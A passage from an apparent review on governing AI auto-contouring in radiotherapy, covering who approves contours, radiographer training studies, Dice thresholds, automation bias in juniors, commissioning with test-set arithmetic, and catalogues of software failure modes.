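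The Royal College of Radiologists gives more specific guidance on who may approve contours. The approver is usually a clinical oncologist, but a department may delegate the task to a radiographer or dosimetrist through its local protocols under the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017, the UK law on medical radiation. Anyone who approves auto-contours must understand the relevant anatomy and the contouring protocol, and must be able to draw the structures by hand and maintain that skill. In a highly automated department, staff may have to deliberately contour some patients by hand to maintain it.

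The College is less clear about who is responsible for a mistake. It describes the professional who approves an auto-contour as "ultimately responsible" for its clinical use, but its advice on daily checking gives ultimate responsibility to the clinical oncologist. The journal version, *Royal College of Radiologists Guidance Statements on the Use of Auto-contouring* (Mackay, Banfill and Bernstein, 2026), also gives overall responsibility to the approver, whom it treats as the operator of a medical device. The two positions are consistent if the reviewer is responsible for the contour and the oncologist for the whole treatment. A department should put that division in writing, because the radiographers and dosimetrists in the King's College London interviews left accountability to an oncologist who would check the contours later.

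The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires hospitals that use high-risk AI, a category that includes most medical software requiring outside assessment, to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Developers must design these systems so that those people can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system's output. The Act as passed applies these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration typically clears contouring software as an aid for trained professionals who review its output, but the clearance does not certify those reviewers.

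National laws also differ on who may take over a doctor's task. Practitioners from Australia, the UK, the Netherlands and Ireland report in *Online adaptive radiotherapy* (Shepherd, Williams and colleagues, 2026) that the UK, Canada, Australia and several European countries readily allow radiographers to check contours and approve adaptive plans under agreed protocols. Elsewhere, the law reserves those decisions for doctors or physicists, even when trained radiographers are available.

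None of these rules sets a measurable standard for reviewers, such as how many cases they must have drawn, how closely their drawings must match a specialist's, or what share of errors they must find.

### Training radiographers to contour

The best evidence that people other than doctors can contour well comes from MR-linacs, treatment machines with a built-in MRI scanner. Hospitals use them for online adaptive radiotherapy, in which staff correct the contours at every session. Having an oncologist present each time is expensive, so some hospitals have trained radiographers to make the corrections.

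At the University Medical Center Utrecht in the Netherlands, trainees first draw the prostate on five scans and discuss any disagreements with an oncologist. Before they may work alone, they must also correct 15 contours during real sessions with an oncologist beside them. Willigenburg, de Muinck Keizer and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of daily online contour adaptation by radiation therapists for prostate cancer*, had oncologists judge the results afterwards. The radiographers didn't know anyone would study their work.

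The Royal Marsden hospital in London first measured a baseline, before its radiographers had completed a training programme. *Interobserver variation of clinical oncologists compared to therapeutic radiographers (RTT) prostate contours* (Adair Smith, Dunlop and colleagues, 2022) had radiographers and clinicians outline the prostate on the same MRI scans, away from the clinic. *Evaluation of therapeutic radiographer contouring* (Adair Smith, Dunlop and colleagues, 2023) tested radiographers after training, during live prostate treatments. *Evaluation of therapeutic radiographer target volume contouring* (Williams, Mohajer and colleagues, 2025) did the same for bladder cancer. The bladder trainees had contoured at least ten practice cases, observed five sessions and contoured in five more under supervision.

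| Study | People | Scans | Median Dice, radiographers against doctors | Clinical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adair Smith and colleagues, prostate, practice setting | 5 radiographers, 5 clinicians | 10 | 0.91 (clinicians: 0.93) | Not measured |
| Willigenburg and colleagues, prostate, live | 8 radiographers, 3 oncologists as judges | 120 sessions, 30 patients | 0.99 and 1.00 | 113 contours acceptable; one session clearly underdosed |
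| Adair Smith and colleagues, prostate, live | 4 radiographers, 7 clinicians | 117 sessions, 6 patients | 0.92 | 51 of 59 plans met the criteria; a consultant accepted the other 8 |
| Williams and colleagues, bladder, live | 4 radiographers, 3 oncologists | 95 sessions, 5 patients | 0.92 | All 46 plans met the mandatory target; 30 met the stricter one |

In the live Royal Marsden studies, either radiographers or doctors contoured each scan during treatment, and the other group contoured it again later. The researchers then calculated the dose that plans based on the radiographers' contours would have delivered to the targets the doctors had drawn. This is a demanding test because the plan has to deliver the intended dose to the tumour region as the doctor drew it, even though it was built on the radiographer's contours.

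For the prostate, 39 of the 59 plans met every mandatory limit, and three more passed because they covered enough of the target. Staff had deliberately reduced one patient's target coverage to protect his bowel, and his nine plans passed because the dose to the doctor's target was within 3% of the planned dose. The other eight plans failed, but a consultant who reviewed all the contours without knowing which had failed judged those eight acceptable. In seven of them, the doctor had drawn a larger target than the radiographer, which doesn't prove that the radiographer's was too small.

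The radiographers were also as quick as the doctors. For the bladder, both groups took a median of six minutes.

The Dice scores are less impressive than they look. In both live Royal Marsden studies, the researchers reset the contour to the version the software had propagated from an earlier scan before the second person edited it, so the radiographer and the doctor started from the same contour. Reviewers in the Essen study left most of the software's error in place, so some of the agreement at the Royal Marsden may come from errors that neither person corrected. In Utrecht, the two oncologists edited the radiographers' finished contours. They changed about half of them, but the median Dice was still 0.99 or 1.00 because most changes affected only one to three slices. A more informative result is that a third, senior oncologist judged seven of the 120 contours to need larger changes.

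The practice-setting study is partly reassuring because its participants appear to have drawn the prostate themselves. It also offers a better comparison than Dice. For each patient, the researchers checked whether the volume of a radiographer's contour fell within the range of the five clinicians' volumes. It did for 30 of 50 contours (60%) of the prostate with the first centimetre of the seminal vesicles, and for 35 (70%) when two centimetres were included.

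On volume, those shares put the radiographers about as close to the five clinicians as a sixth clinician would have been. If six people of equal skill outline the same prostate, each has a one in six chance of drawing the largest contour and a one in six chance of drawing the smallest. A sixth clinician would therefore fall within the other five's range 67% of the time. Two contours of the same volume can still differ in position, and the researchers found the largest discrepancies at the top and bottom of the prostate.

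The choice of patients also helped the radiographers. The live prostate study began with seven men and excluded one because a doctor had to attend all his sessions. Staff found it hard to see on his scans where the bowel, seminal vesicles and rectum met. Calling a doctor was the right decision, and other departments could make it a rule when boundaries are this unclear. But the published figures cover only patients whose anatomy was clear enough to delegate the work to radiographers.

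The radiographers had other support too. Doctors drew or approved the contours at the first session, and at the Royal Marsden a guide to the individual patient's target stayed visible at the console. Even so, Adair Smith and colleagues describe two sessions, one involving the rectum and the other the bowel, in which staff accepted the software's contour during treatment and a colleague corrected it afterwards. Staff had little time, and their practice during treatment was to redraw organs only near the target and only where the propagated contour seemed inadequate.

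Together, these studies are good evidence that trained radiographers can adapt an approved prostate or bladder target about as well as doctors can in patients whose anatomy is reasonably clear.

### The search for a pass mark

Delegation would be easier if a department could set a pass mark for contours, and Adair Smith and colleagues looked for one. Plans based on radiographers' contours with a Dice score above 0.90 met the mandatory dose to the target, except for one man whose coverage staff had deliberately reduced. Between 0.85 and 0.90, ten of the 20 plans met it. Smith's group therefore proposed 0.90 as the threshold for a clinically acceptable plan.

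Later results don't support using Dice alone. The hospital checked 20 more sessions after radiographers had taken over the task, and two plans missed the dose criteria, with Dice scores of 0.88 and 0.94. In Utrecht, the only session with clear underdosing had a Dice score of 0.91, so a pass mark of 0.90 would have accepted the contour. The radiographer had left out part of the seminal vesicles. The dose to 99% of the target was 35.8 Gy when calculated on the radiographer's contour, but 33.5 to 33.8 Gy on the oncologists' contours.

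Williams and colleagues found no correlation between Dice and PTV coverage for the bladder. They attribute this to the generous margins, which ranged from 5 mm at the sides to 15 mm at the front and top. The live prostate study used a 3 mm margin for the part of the target that received the full dose. Because margins differ this much, a Dice score that is acceptable in one treatment can indicate a problem in another.

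In *Dosimetric equivalence of deep learning prostate contours after LDR brachytherapy*, Archambault (2026) compared software and expert contours in 429 men with radioactive seeds implanted in the prostate. On average, the dose figures were equivalent, meaning they differed by no more than the normal variation between human experts. But the share of men whose own figures were equivalent ranged from 56% to 90%, depending on the dose measure and the software. The Dice score needed to be 90% sure of equivalence for an individual ranged from 0.864 to 0.958. Dose changes very steeply around implanted seeds, so these thresholds don't apply to external beams. Even so, such variation within one treatment of one organ is further evidence that no single threshold can be right for every structure in a department.

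A more defensible test compares the trainee's contours with those of several specialists on the same scans, as the Royal Marsden did at the start. The test then uses a plan based on the trainee's contours to calculate the dose to the specialists' contours. This takes more work than calculating a Dice score because several specialists have to contour the same cases, so a department might do it only for the structures it most wants to delegate.

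### Dosimetrists editing head and neck contours

The Royal Marsden and Utrecht studies concern radiographers and targets. The closest evidence on dosimetrists and organs at risk comes from Norway. In *Time efficiency, geometric accuracy, and clinical impact of AI-assisted contouring* (Søbstad, Sulen and colleagues, 2025), 11 dosimetrists certified by their department outlined 12 organs by hand in 20 patients with head and neck cancer. Ten people, most of them from the same group, then edited a commercial program's contours of ten of those organs.

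| | By hand | Software, then edited | Software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median staff time per patient | 55 minutes | 17 minutes | – |
| Mean Dice with the reference | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Typical spread in Dice (standard deviation) | 0.064 | 0.036 | 0.034 |
| Average excess in maximum brainstem dose | 2.5 Gy | 2.7 Gy | 3.0 Gy |

Unlike the two Iranian oncologists who did worse on the prostate when they edited, these dosimetrists were as accurate when editing as when drawing by hand, and editing took less than a third of the time. This is a strong practical case for letting them do the work. The comparison somewhat favours them, though, because some were scored against contours they had helped to create. A senior dosimetrist had drawn the reference contours, two colleagues had corrected them, and the people who made the reference also took part in the editing.

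The software drew the brainstem and spinal cord wider than the dosimetrists did by hand, and the editors mostly left the extra width in place. Søbstad and colleagues interpret the small edits as a sign that the software was reliable, but editors who deferred to the software would also have made small edits. The extra width protects the cord, but it may reduce the dose to the target if the tumour is close by.

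The muscles that constrict the throat were hard for everyone to contour. Dice was mostly between 0.6 and 0.7 whether the dosimetrists drew the contours, edited the software's or left the task to the software, although all the dosimetrists had the same certificate and followed the same protocol. Training can teach a convention for where to draw a faint border, but people will still place it differently. Certifying a dosimetrist for "head and neck" would hide the difference between these muscles and the jawbone, where Dice was above 0.9 by every method.

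### Drawing a familiar organ and finding a rare error

Reviewing auto-contours differs from the task these studies tested. The radiographers adapted contours of one organ that they had just trained on, in patients for whom a doctor had already approved a contour. On a new planning scan, a reviewer may have to check dozens of contours with no earlier versions for comparison, and find the rare poor one when nearly all are good.

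The studies were also too small to provide much evidence about rare errors. If software makes a serious error in one contour out of a hundred, a set of 59 independent contours will contain no such error 55% of the time. The 59 radiographer sessions in the live prostate study came from only six men, so they were less varied than 59 independent contours would be. Even if one serious error had occurred and a radiographer had caught it, that would not show how often radiographers catch such errors.

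Williams and colleagues expect that training radiographers to contour now will equip them to verify automatic contours later. This is plausible, since a reviewer who knows where a border runs can more easily notice when the software gets it wrong. However, their study didn't test this, and the College treats reviewing as a separate skill. Competence also doesn't transfer far between regions of the body, since learning to contour the prostate doesn't teach a radiographer the borders of the larynx. The only direct way to measure whether a reviewer finds mistakes is to plant errors in the contours, which researchers have tried with residents.

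To ensure that approvals reflect current skill, Shepherd and colleagues recommend that a multidisciplinary team assess each radiographer live with several patients before granting independence, and that the department then review cases periodically and audit contours. They also recommend that radiographers requalify after a long absence, a software upgrade, a change in workflow or a loss of confidence. The software upgrade is the easiest to overlook because the radiographer hasn't changed, but a new version may make mistakes that the reviewer has never seen. Shepherd and colleagues run or promote such services themselves, and they call for global credentialing standards, which don't yet exist.

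### Junior doctors working with the software

Software can improve the contours that trainees and newly qualified doctors produce without improving their ability to check one. The largest experiment on this took place in Bangladesh. Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy-Change-Aware Bidirectional Selective State-Space Memory*, had 17 radiation oncologists outline organs and targets in the chests of 305 patients, with and without software, at least four weeks apart. A panel of three oncologists set the reference contours. The score was the volume shared by a contour and its reference, divided by the total volume the two cover, which is lower than Dice unless the match is perfect.

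| | Juniors (under 10 years) | Seniors (10 to 15 years) | Experts (20 years or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap score, by hand | 0.861 | 0.905 | 0.949 |
| Overlap score, with software | 0.925 | 0.949 | 0.970 |
| Asked for advice, by hand | 51.6% | 19.1% | 4.6% |
| Asked for advice, with software | 13.5% | 4.7% | 0.6% |
| Confidence, by hand | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Confidence, with software | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
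| Accepted the software's contour unedited | 30.8% | 40.8% | 65.7% |

On a favourable reading, the juniors asked for less advice because they needed less. Their software-assisted contours were closer to the panel's than the seniors' hand-drawn contours were. They also had more reason to feel confident. The interface could show them where the software was uncertain, and readers switched this feature on in 88% of assisted cases. Fewer interruptions are a benefit in hospitals where patients wait a day or two for an overworked oncologist.

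The software's unedited contours scored 0.923. The juniors edited about 69% of them and spent half an hour on each patient, but raised the average score only to 0.925. The experts edited only about a third of the contours and raised it to 0.970. The experts seem to have known which contours to change, while the juniors largely didn't. This suggests that the juniors' better results came mostly from the software, and that their review added little protection against its mistakes.

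The fall in requests for advice matters more here. Each request brings in someone who knows the anatomy better, and juniors made about three quarters fewer of them. The averages don't show whether juniors still asked whenever the software was badly wrong, in which case nothing important was lost. They may instead have stopped asking because the screen already showed a neat contour. The department would then have lost most of its second looks at the work of its least experienced reviewers, and those reviewers would have lost chances to learn from colleagues.

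The exact figures need confirmation for two reasons. The researchers who ran the experiment also built the software. And at an average of 155 minutes per patient, each junior would have spent about 790 hours on the hand-drawn cases alone, which is unusually long for a study of this kind.

A randomised trial in Boston tested the same idea during treatment. ASCO AI in Oncology's *AI Auto-Segmentation Narrows the Gap Between Trainee and Attending Contours* (2026) reports on the trial, which Bryce Thomsen of Brigham and Women's Hospital and the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute presented at a conference. It covered 36 prostate cancer patients having high-dose-rate brachytherapy, in which doctors place a radioactive source inside the prostate through needles. The 16 learners (13 residents and three fellows or junior attending physicians) each had experience of fewer than 20 such cases. They contoured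 the prostate on ultrasound by hand in half the patients and edited the software's contour in the other half.

With software, the learners finished about six minutes sooner, and their contours were closer to the final version that an experienced physician approved. The least experienced residents benefited most. But the physician produced that final version by adjusting the learner's contour, so a closer match could mean either that the learner's contour was better or that the physician found less to object to in a smooth, plausible one. The physician didn't know whether software had helped, which prevents conscious favouring of the software but not anchoring on the existing contour.

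It is sensible for a department to let juniors use the software but stop relying on them to ask for help when they feel unsure. The software makes people more confident, usually with good reason, so their confidence becomes a poor guide to the cases where they are wrong. A rule that sends certain structures to a specialist, however confident the junior is, avoids this problem.

### Whether skills fade

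The Bangladeshi juniors could draw the organs by hand, but future reviewers may have had much less practice. *Auto-Contouring in Residency* (Thompson, 2025), by a resident at the University of Florida, describes a survey at one institution in which teachers and trainees disagreed about how auto-contouring affected residents' learning. The teachers had found wrong auto-contours in residents' work and couldn't tell whether the residents had noticed. They also thought less repetition weakened the residents' grasp of anatomy on CT. The residents believed the software had improved their understanding and left them time to learn other things. Both groups still thought the software helped residents' education overall.

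Neither side measured anyone's skill, and both are poorly placed to judge it. The residents can't easily recognise anatomy they never learned, and the teachers may overvalue the way they were taught. Thompson openly wonders whether he or she now relies on the tools too much to identify every critical structure without them.

The usual reply is that outlining organs was never the core of the profession, as one oncologist interviewed by the King's researchers said of "lumps and bumps". This is right for organs like the lung, where tracing the edge through a hundred slices teaches little after the first few patients and a clinician could spend the time better on the tumour. The reply is weaker for organs with less obvious borders, which people learn by drawing. To outline a rectum, a trainee has to decide which slice the sigmoid colon begins on, and somebody who has only ever approved that decision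 may never have thought about it. An experienced oncologist who stops drawing may lose some skill, but a trainee who never draws doesn't develop it, which is harder to notice because there is no earlier performance to compare with.

Thompson reports that some training programmes allow unrestricted use of auto-contouring, some forbid it, and others require residents to contour by hand in their second postgraduate year. Thompson drew the organs freehand for the first few plans at each new cancer site, then compared these drawings with the software's version. Residents who do this decide where a border lies before seeing the software's, so they find out where they were wrong.

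The College's advice to keep drawing some cases by hand could work in a similar way for qualified staff, and it needn't take much time. In the Norwegian study, drawing 12 organs took 38 minutes longer than editing their contours. If a dosimetrist drew one patient in 20 by hand, the extra time would average just under two minutes per patient. The drawings would also give the department a regular measure of how well each reviewer can contour without help.

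### Assigning structures to reviewers

A department can use that measure to decide approvals structure by structure. Three considerations matter most. The first is how clearly the edge shows on the scan, since a reviewer can't check a border the image doesn't show. The second is how much the contour affects the dose, and it has the most effect where the structure lies close to the target. The third is whether the reviewer has demonstrated skill on that structure. The evidence should be recent contours, drawn without software on the kind of scan the department uses, that specialists found as good as a colleague's. The Utrecht and Royal Marsden programmes required five to ten practice cases, but nobody has tested whether that is enough. Years of service are a weak substitute for demonstrated skill, since experience beyond the second year made no visible difference in Essen.

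From these considerations, a department could adopt four rules:

- If the border depends on a treatment decision, only a specialist approves the contour, meaning the oncologist for that cancer, with a radiologist's help if the imaging is unclear.
- If the edge is clear and the reviewer has demonstrated skill, the reviewer approves it alone.
- If the edge is unclear and the reviewer has demonstrated skill, the reviewer approves it alone where little dose depends on it, and otherwise gets a second look.
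- If the reviewer hasn't demonstrated skill, someone who has takes a second look at a structure with a clear edge, and a specialist approves one with an unclear edge.

The table applies these rules to an imaginary radiographer in a department that mostly treats prostate cancer. She has shown that she can contour the pelvic organs and has completed an MR-linac programme like the Royal Marsden's, but she has never contoured the head and neck. The classifications are illustrative, and each department would need to check them against its own scans and plans.

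| Structure | Visible edge | Dose that depends on it | Her demonstrated skill | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of the thigh bones, prostate plan | Clear | Usually little | Yes | Sole approval |
| Bladder, prostate plan | Clear | Much, near the target | Yes | Sole approval |
| Sigmoid colon, well above the beams | Hard to follow | Little | Yes | Sole approval |
| Rectum beside the prostate | Unclear in places, including the upper end | Much | Yes | Second look |
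| Prostate CTV, adapted on daily MRI from an approved contour | Mostly clear, weaker at top and bottom | Much, with small margins | Yes | Second look: oncologist attends the first session and checks a sample of later ones |
| Prostate CTV, first plan | Partly unclear; the extent is a treatment decision | Much | Not applicable | Specialist only |
| Pelvic lymph node CTV | Mostly convention | Much | Not applicable | Specialist only |
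| Jawbone, head and neck plan | Clear | Moderate | No | Second look |
| Throat constrictor muscles | Faint | Moderate | No | Specialist only |
| Spinal cord beside a tumour, on CT | Faint | Very much | No | Specialist only |

Her training can change some of these assignments. If she learns to contour the head and neck and her contours prove reliable, she can approve the jawbone alone, and the spinal cord and throat muscles need only a second look. No matter how well she contours, the oncologist still approves the first prostate CTV, because someone has to decide how much of the seminal vesicles to treat, and that depends on the stage of the disease.

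The adapted prostate is the hardest row to classify. In the studies, radiographers approved these contours on their own after the first session, with results good enough to defend the practice. Checking a sample later can't protect the patient at the session already delivered, but it can stop an error from recurring at the next one. In Utrecht, one of 120 sessions was clearly underdosed. That would probably have mattered little to a patient with four other sessions, unless the same part of the seminal vesicles had been left out each time.

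A patient's anatomy can be a reason to depart from the table. A hip replacement may blur the edge of the bladder on CT, or earlier surgery may have moved the bowel. The structure should then go to the next level of approval, even if the radiographer usually approves it alone. The Royal Marsden similarly kept a doctor present for the man whose organs were hard to tell apart.

Reviewers normally check contours before anyone has made the plan, so the department has to fill in the dose column from typical plans for each treatment. If the actual plan has a steep fall in dose across a structure that only one person approved, the planner should be able to send that contour back for a second look.

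Second looks also take time. Waiting for scheduled review sessions already slowed the AI pathway in the King's study, and if every structure needed two people, the second reviewer would have little time for each. Asking for a second look at a named part of a structure makes more sense. For the man with prostate cancer, the radiographer would approve his bladder and thigh bones herself, and a colleague would check only the front wall of his rectum and the slices where it becomes the sigmoid colon.

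## Finding out where the tool fails before relying on review

A department can ask for a second look at one part of a contour only if it knows which parts the software tends to get wrong. It learns this through commissioning, which means testing the tool on its own patients' scans before using it clinically. The Royal College of Radiologists advises every department to do this, because a product can perform differently between hospitals with different patients, scanners or contouring habits.

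Commissioning matters most when reviewers lack specialist knowledge. An oncologist who treats prostate cancer may notice that a rectum contour ends two slices early. A radiographer new to the pelvis probably won't, but can check the upper end of every rectum contour after learning that the software often stops short there. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* (Baroudi, Brock and colleagues, 2023) lists such training, on how reliable the software is in particular situations, as one possible defence against automation bias.

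Vendors provide little information about where their tools fail. In *Guidance on selecting and evaluating AI auto-segmentation systems in clinical radiotherapy* (2025), Rusanov, Ebert and colleagues compared six products for a hospital in Western Australia. Only one vendor stated that its tool might do worse on patients with unusual postures or prostheses.

### Choosing the test patients

The College recommends testing the tool on at least 20 local patients for each clinical protocol. Some should be unusual: very large or very small, with metal implants or previous surgery, or with artefacts (false streaks and shadows) on the scan.

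A test of the Japanese product RatoGuide shows how much unusual patients matter. In *Clinical evaluation of novel deep learning‐based auto‐segmentation software*, Tozuka, Saito and colleagues (2026) ran the software on 69 patients, 39 of them chosen for atypical anatomy or scans. Four reviewers scored the contours, and a contour failed if at least two of them thought it needed redrawing from scratch or that the software hadn't recognised the organ.

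In the ten men with ordinary pelvic anatomy, no contour failed. The other 24 men had a hip replacement, a lot of gas in the rectum, or a gel spacer that pushes the rectum away from the prostate. In this group, the software failed on the rectum in four men, the bladder in three and the seminal vesicles in nine. A department that tested the software only on men with ordinary anatomy would have missed all of these failures.

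It is also hard to guess which unusual features will make the tool fail. In the chest, the failure rate for aorta contours rose from 10% in ordinary patients to 60% in atypical ones, most of whom had a collapsed lung. The heart contour never failed in the five patients with pacemakers, despite the metal. Two of the researchers hold stock in the manufacturer, which makes the unfavourable findings more convincing.

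*Validation of a deep-learning segmentation model* reports that a head and neck model produced unusable contours for scans in orientations absent from its training data.

A small test is much more informative if it deliberately includes unusual patients. Suppose one patient in 50 has a hip replacement, and the software misdraws the bladder in half of those patients. The failure affects one patient in 100, so 20 patients picked at random have only an 18% chance of including it. Four patients with hip replacements have a 94% chance. However, a test set chosen this way overstates how often the tool fails in everyday use, so the department should report results for ordinary and unusual patients separately.

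### The arithmetic of 20 cases

Twenty patients are enough to show that a tool draws an organ badly in most people. They are far too few to find rare failures. If a failure affects a share *p* of patients, the chance that it appears at least once among *n* randomly chosen patients is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a failure affects one patient in 100, the chance that a 20-patient test includes at least one such case is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. More than four out of five departments that ran the recommended test would not encounter the failure.

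A clean result therefore says little about safety. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give a formula for the highest failure rate that is still compatible with seeing no failures in *n* patients:

1 − α^(1/*n*)

Here α is the accepted risk of setting the limit too low, usually 0.05. For 20 patients with no failures, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. If the software failed in 14% of patients, a test of 20 patients would still find no failures about one time in 20.

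| Patients tested | Chance of seeing a failure that affects 1 in 100 | Highest failure rate compatible with a clean test |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 14% |
| 60 | 45% | 5% |
| 100 | 63% | 3% |
| 300 | 95% | 1% |

Seeing one failure doesn't show how often the tool fails either. *Clinical evaluation and regression test of a commercial deep‐learning auto‐segmentation model* (Barati, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston of the tool built into a widely used planning system, using 18 to 21 patients for each region of the body. In one of the 18 chest patients, the software drew the spinal canal along the chest wall. In one of the 21 breast patients, it labelled a shoulder as breast. One failure in 18 is compatible with a true rate between about 0.1% and 27%.

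The Houston team also picked its patients at random and describes their anatomy as typical, so the test provides little information about unusual patients. Barati and colleagues recommend reporting rare failures separately from the averages, which can look good even when one contour is in the wrong part of the body.

### Gross failures in 500 patients

Few departments could prepare reference contours for 300 patients per protocol, but a cancer centre in Liverpool had enough old contours to run a test on 500 patients. Temple and Rowbottom (2024), in *Gross failure rates and failure modes for a commercial AI‐based auto‐segmentation algorithm*, ran a commercial program on head and neck scans and compared its contours of the brainstem, the jawbone and the two parotids (the large saliva glands in front of the ears) with those staff had drawn by hand.

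The researchers first used 50 other patients, with carefully checked contours, to establish the program's average Dice score for each organ. They defined a gross failure as a score more than three standard deviations below that average. An expert inspected all 44 contours that fell below the limit and found that the manual contour was at fault in 20 of them. The other 24 were true software failures, or 1.2% of the 2,000 contours.

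| Organ | Dice limit for a gross failure | Software failures in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstem | 0.63 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Jawbone | 0.85 | 11 (2.2%) |
| Left parotid | 0.58 | 7 (1.4%) |
| Right parotid | 0.51 | 4 (0.8%) |

Unusual anatomy, such as changes from surgery, accounted for 15 of the failures, dental artefacts for four, and the patient's position for three. Two had no obvious cause.

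The failure rates for different organs aren't directly comparable, because the limits differ. A jawbone contour failed if its Dice score was 0.84, while a right parotid contour passed with a score of 0.52. The jawbone's higher failure rate may partly reflect its stricter limit, and some of the parotid contours that passed must have needed a lot of editing.

The 1.2% failure rate is per contour, but a reviewer works patient by patient. If no patient had more than one failure, 24 failures in 500 patients means about one patient in 21 had a failed contour. That counts only four of the 22 organs the program outlines.

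### Comparing contours and calculating dose

To measure errors, a department needs reference contours it can trust. The College accepts a consensus contour, or clinical contours that at least two independent clinicians have checked. Rusanov and colleagues prefer to combine the contours of at least three experts. This takes more time but shows how much the experts disagree, which gives the department a realistic standard for the software. The experts should draw their contours without seeing the software's, to avoid anchoring.

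The College advises using several measures together, and one of the Liverpool failures shows why. The software's right parotid contour stopped at the level where dental work had streaked the image, leaving out the lower part of the gland. The researchers' version of the Hausdorff distance compared the contours slice by slice and ignored slices that had only one of them, so the result was 7.6 mm, well within the 22.8 mm limit. The failure did show up in the Dice score. In other cases, such as the simplified rectum example, the problem doesn't show up in Dice. Departments should also check their own calculations. Rusanov and colleagues cite a comparison in which hospitals' homemade versions of the same measures differed by up to 200%.

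The next step is to find out whether the errors change the dose. Rusanov and colleagues describe three ways to do this:

- Make a plan from the unedited auto-contours and calculate the dose it would give to the corrected ones.
- Make a plan from one expert's contours and calculate the dose to the software's contours, the corrected ones and a second expert's.
- Make a plan from the corrected auto-contours and calculate the dose to contours drawn by hand.

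The first is the most useful for a department worried about over-trust, because it shows what would happen to patients if reviewers approved everything. The second shows whether the software's errors matter more than ordinary disagreement between experts. The third tests the software and its human editors together.

Tozuka and colleagues took a simpler approach with their 34 pelvic patients. They kept the dose distribution each man had received and calculated organ doses from both the clinical contours and the software's. In one man, the dose to the most heavily irradiated part of the rectum exceeded its limit with the clinical contour but met it with the software's. The software had left out the part of the rectum next to the target, so its dose figure was 4.25 Gy too low. Errors in the other direction were more common. With the software's contours, the rectal dose appeared to exceed a limit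 it actually met in seven men, and the bladder dose did in five. A planner who believed those figures might have reduced the dose near the tumour unnecessarily.

A small typical dose difference can be falsely reassuring, because a few patients may have much larger ones. Baroudi and colleagues found that 78% of the dose studies they reviewed reported no difference or a very small one, while 22% reported a significant one. In Houston, the software often made the oesophagus contour too short. The median difference in mean oesophageal dose was about 1% of the prescribed dose, but the average was 12%, because the difference reached about 46% in a few patients. The College notes that dose tests usually need more patients than geometric ones, since tumours vary in size and position.

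Somebody also has to look at every test contour, because visual inspection remains the main way to find rare failures. Departments usually score contours by how much editing they need, which makes sense when the aim is to save time but can be misleading about safety. Because adding a few slices is easy, Tozuka's reviewers passed some oesophagus contours that ended abruptly. An easily corrected error is harmless only if the reviewer notices it, so a department should also record how noticeable each error is.

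### The errors software makes

Different products make different errors. *Evaluation and failure analysis of four commercial deep learning‐based autosegmentation software* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined the worst contours that four products drew on abdominal scans of 111 patients. One product often broke the kidneys into fragments when the patient had received contrast dye. Another tended to extend the liver into the heart or stomach. A third left out the renal pelvis, where urine collects, apparently because it followed a different contouring guideline. The manufacturers have since updated these versions, which date from 2021 and 2022, so the particular errors matter less than the fact that they differed between products.

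The table lists the main kinds of error. None of the studies tested who could spot which errors, so the last column is a judgement.

| Kind of error | Example | Noticeable without specialist anatomy? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing slices or fragments | Kidney contour in pieces (Fan and colleagues) | Yes, especially in the side view |
| Wrong place | Spinal canal drawn along the chest wall (Barati and colleagues) | Yes |
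| Wrong length | Oesophagus contour that ends too early (Barati and colleagues) | Only if the reviewer knows where it should end |
| Metal artefact | Parotid contour that stops at streaks from dental work (Temple and Rowbottom) | The streaks are; the missing tissue may not be |
| Anatomy altered by surgery | Jawbone contour that includes a metal plate (Temple and Rowbottom) | The plate is; a moved or missing organ often isn't |
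| Organ displaced by tumour | Oesophagus beside a tumour in the middle of the chest (Royal College of Radiologists) | No |
| Neighbouring tissue included | Enlarged prostate labelled as bladder (Wang and colleagues) | No |
| Small structure slightly misplaced | Optic nerve or cochlea, part of the inner ear (Royal College of Radiologists) | No |

A reviewer without specialist knowledge can often recognise the conditions in which the tool tends to fail, even when they can't see the error itself. Anyone can learn to spot dental streaks or a metal plate, and the patient's notes will mention a hip replacement or a collapsed lung. A department can therefore tell a reviewer who doesn't know the parotid well to send its contour to a colleague whenever streaks cross the gland.

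Other errors come with no such warning. In a study of rectal cancer in Beijing, Wang and colleagues found that the software had labelled a pelvic floor muscle as lymph node disease. An MRI scan could have revealed the mistake, but a reviewer would first have to suspect one. Errors in small structures are also easy to miss, because an outline can look neat even when an error of a few millimetres misplaces much of the organ. *Cross‐anatomical evaluation of a deep‐learning auto‐contouring system* describes this weakness in two products and cites a study of one of them in which the dose to certain structures was off by more than 30 Gy. To catch errors like these, the department needs a reviewer who knows the anatomy.

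### Writing the scope of use and the error list

The test results should lead to two documents. The first, the scope of use, states which structures, scans, treatments and patient groups the department has tested, and which it excludes. The College's examples of possible exclusions include patients with artificial hips, previous surgery or pacemakers. Ideally the department tests the software on such patients first and excludes them if it does badly.

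In a hypothetical prostate department, the entry for the rectum might cover men lying on their backs for a planning CT and exclude those with a hip replacement, a gel spacer or previous bowel surgery. It should also require the scan to include the whole rectum. *Automated offline adaptive radiotherapy through CBCT imaging* reports very poor contours of the breast on the untreated side when the edge of the image cut off even a small part of it. Staff can check most of these conditions without specialist knowledge of anatomy. If a patient falls outside the scope, somebody draws the structure by hand.

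The scope should also define each structure, because the same name can mean different things. In Houston's clinical records, "spinal cord" meant the spinal canal, the wider bony channel around the cord. A reviewer who doesn't know the local convention could needlessly change a good contour or approve one that follows another hospital's rules. A tool may also be unsuitable for a whole region of the body. The Houston team rejected the breast contours because they differed too much from local practice.

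The second document is the list of known errors, which reviewers use when they check a patient. Instead of a vague warning such as "take care with the rectum", a useful entry gives the place, the direction of the error and what to do about it. The imaginary department's list might include these two entries:

- **Rectum, upper end.** The contour stopped one to three slices too low in six of 24 test patients. Check the side view and compare with the landmark in the protocol.
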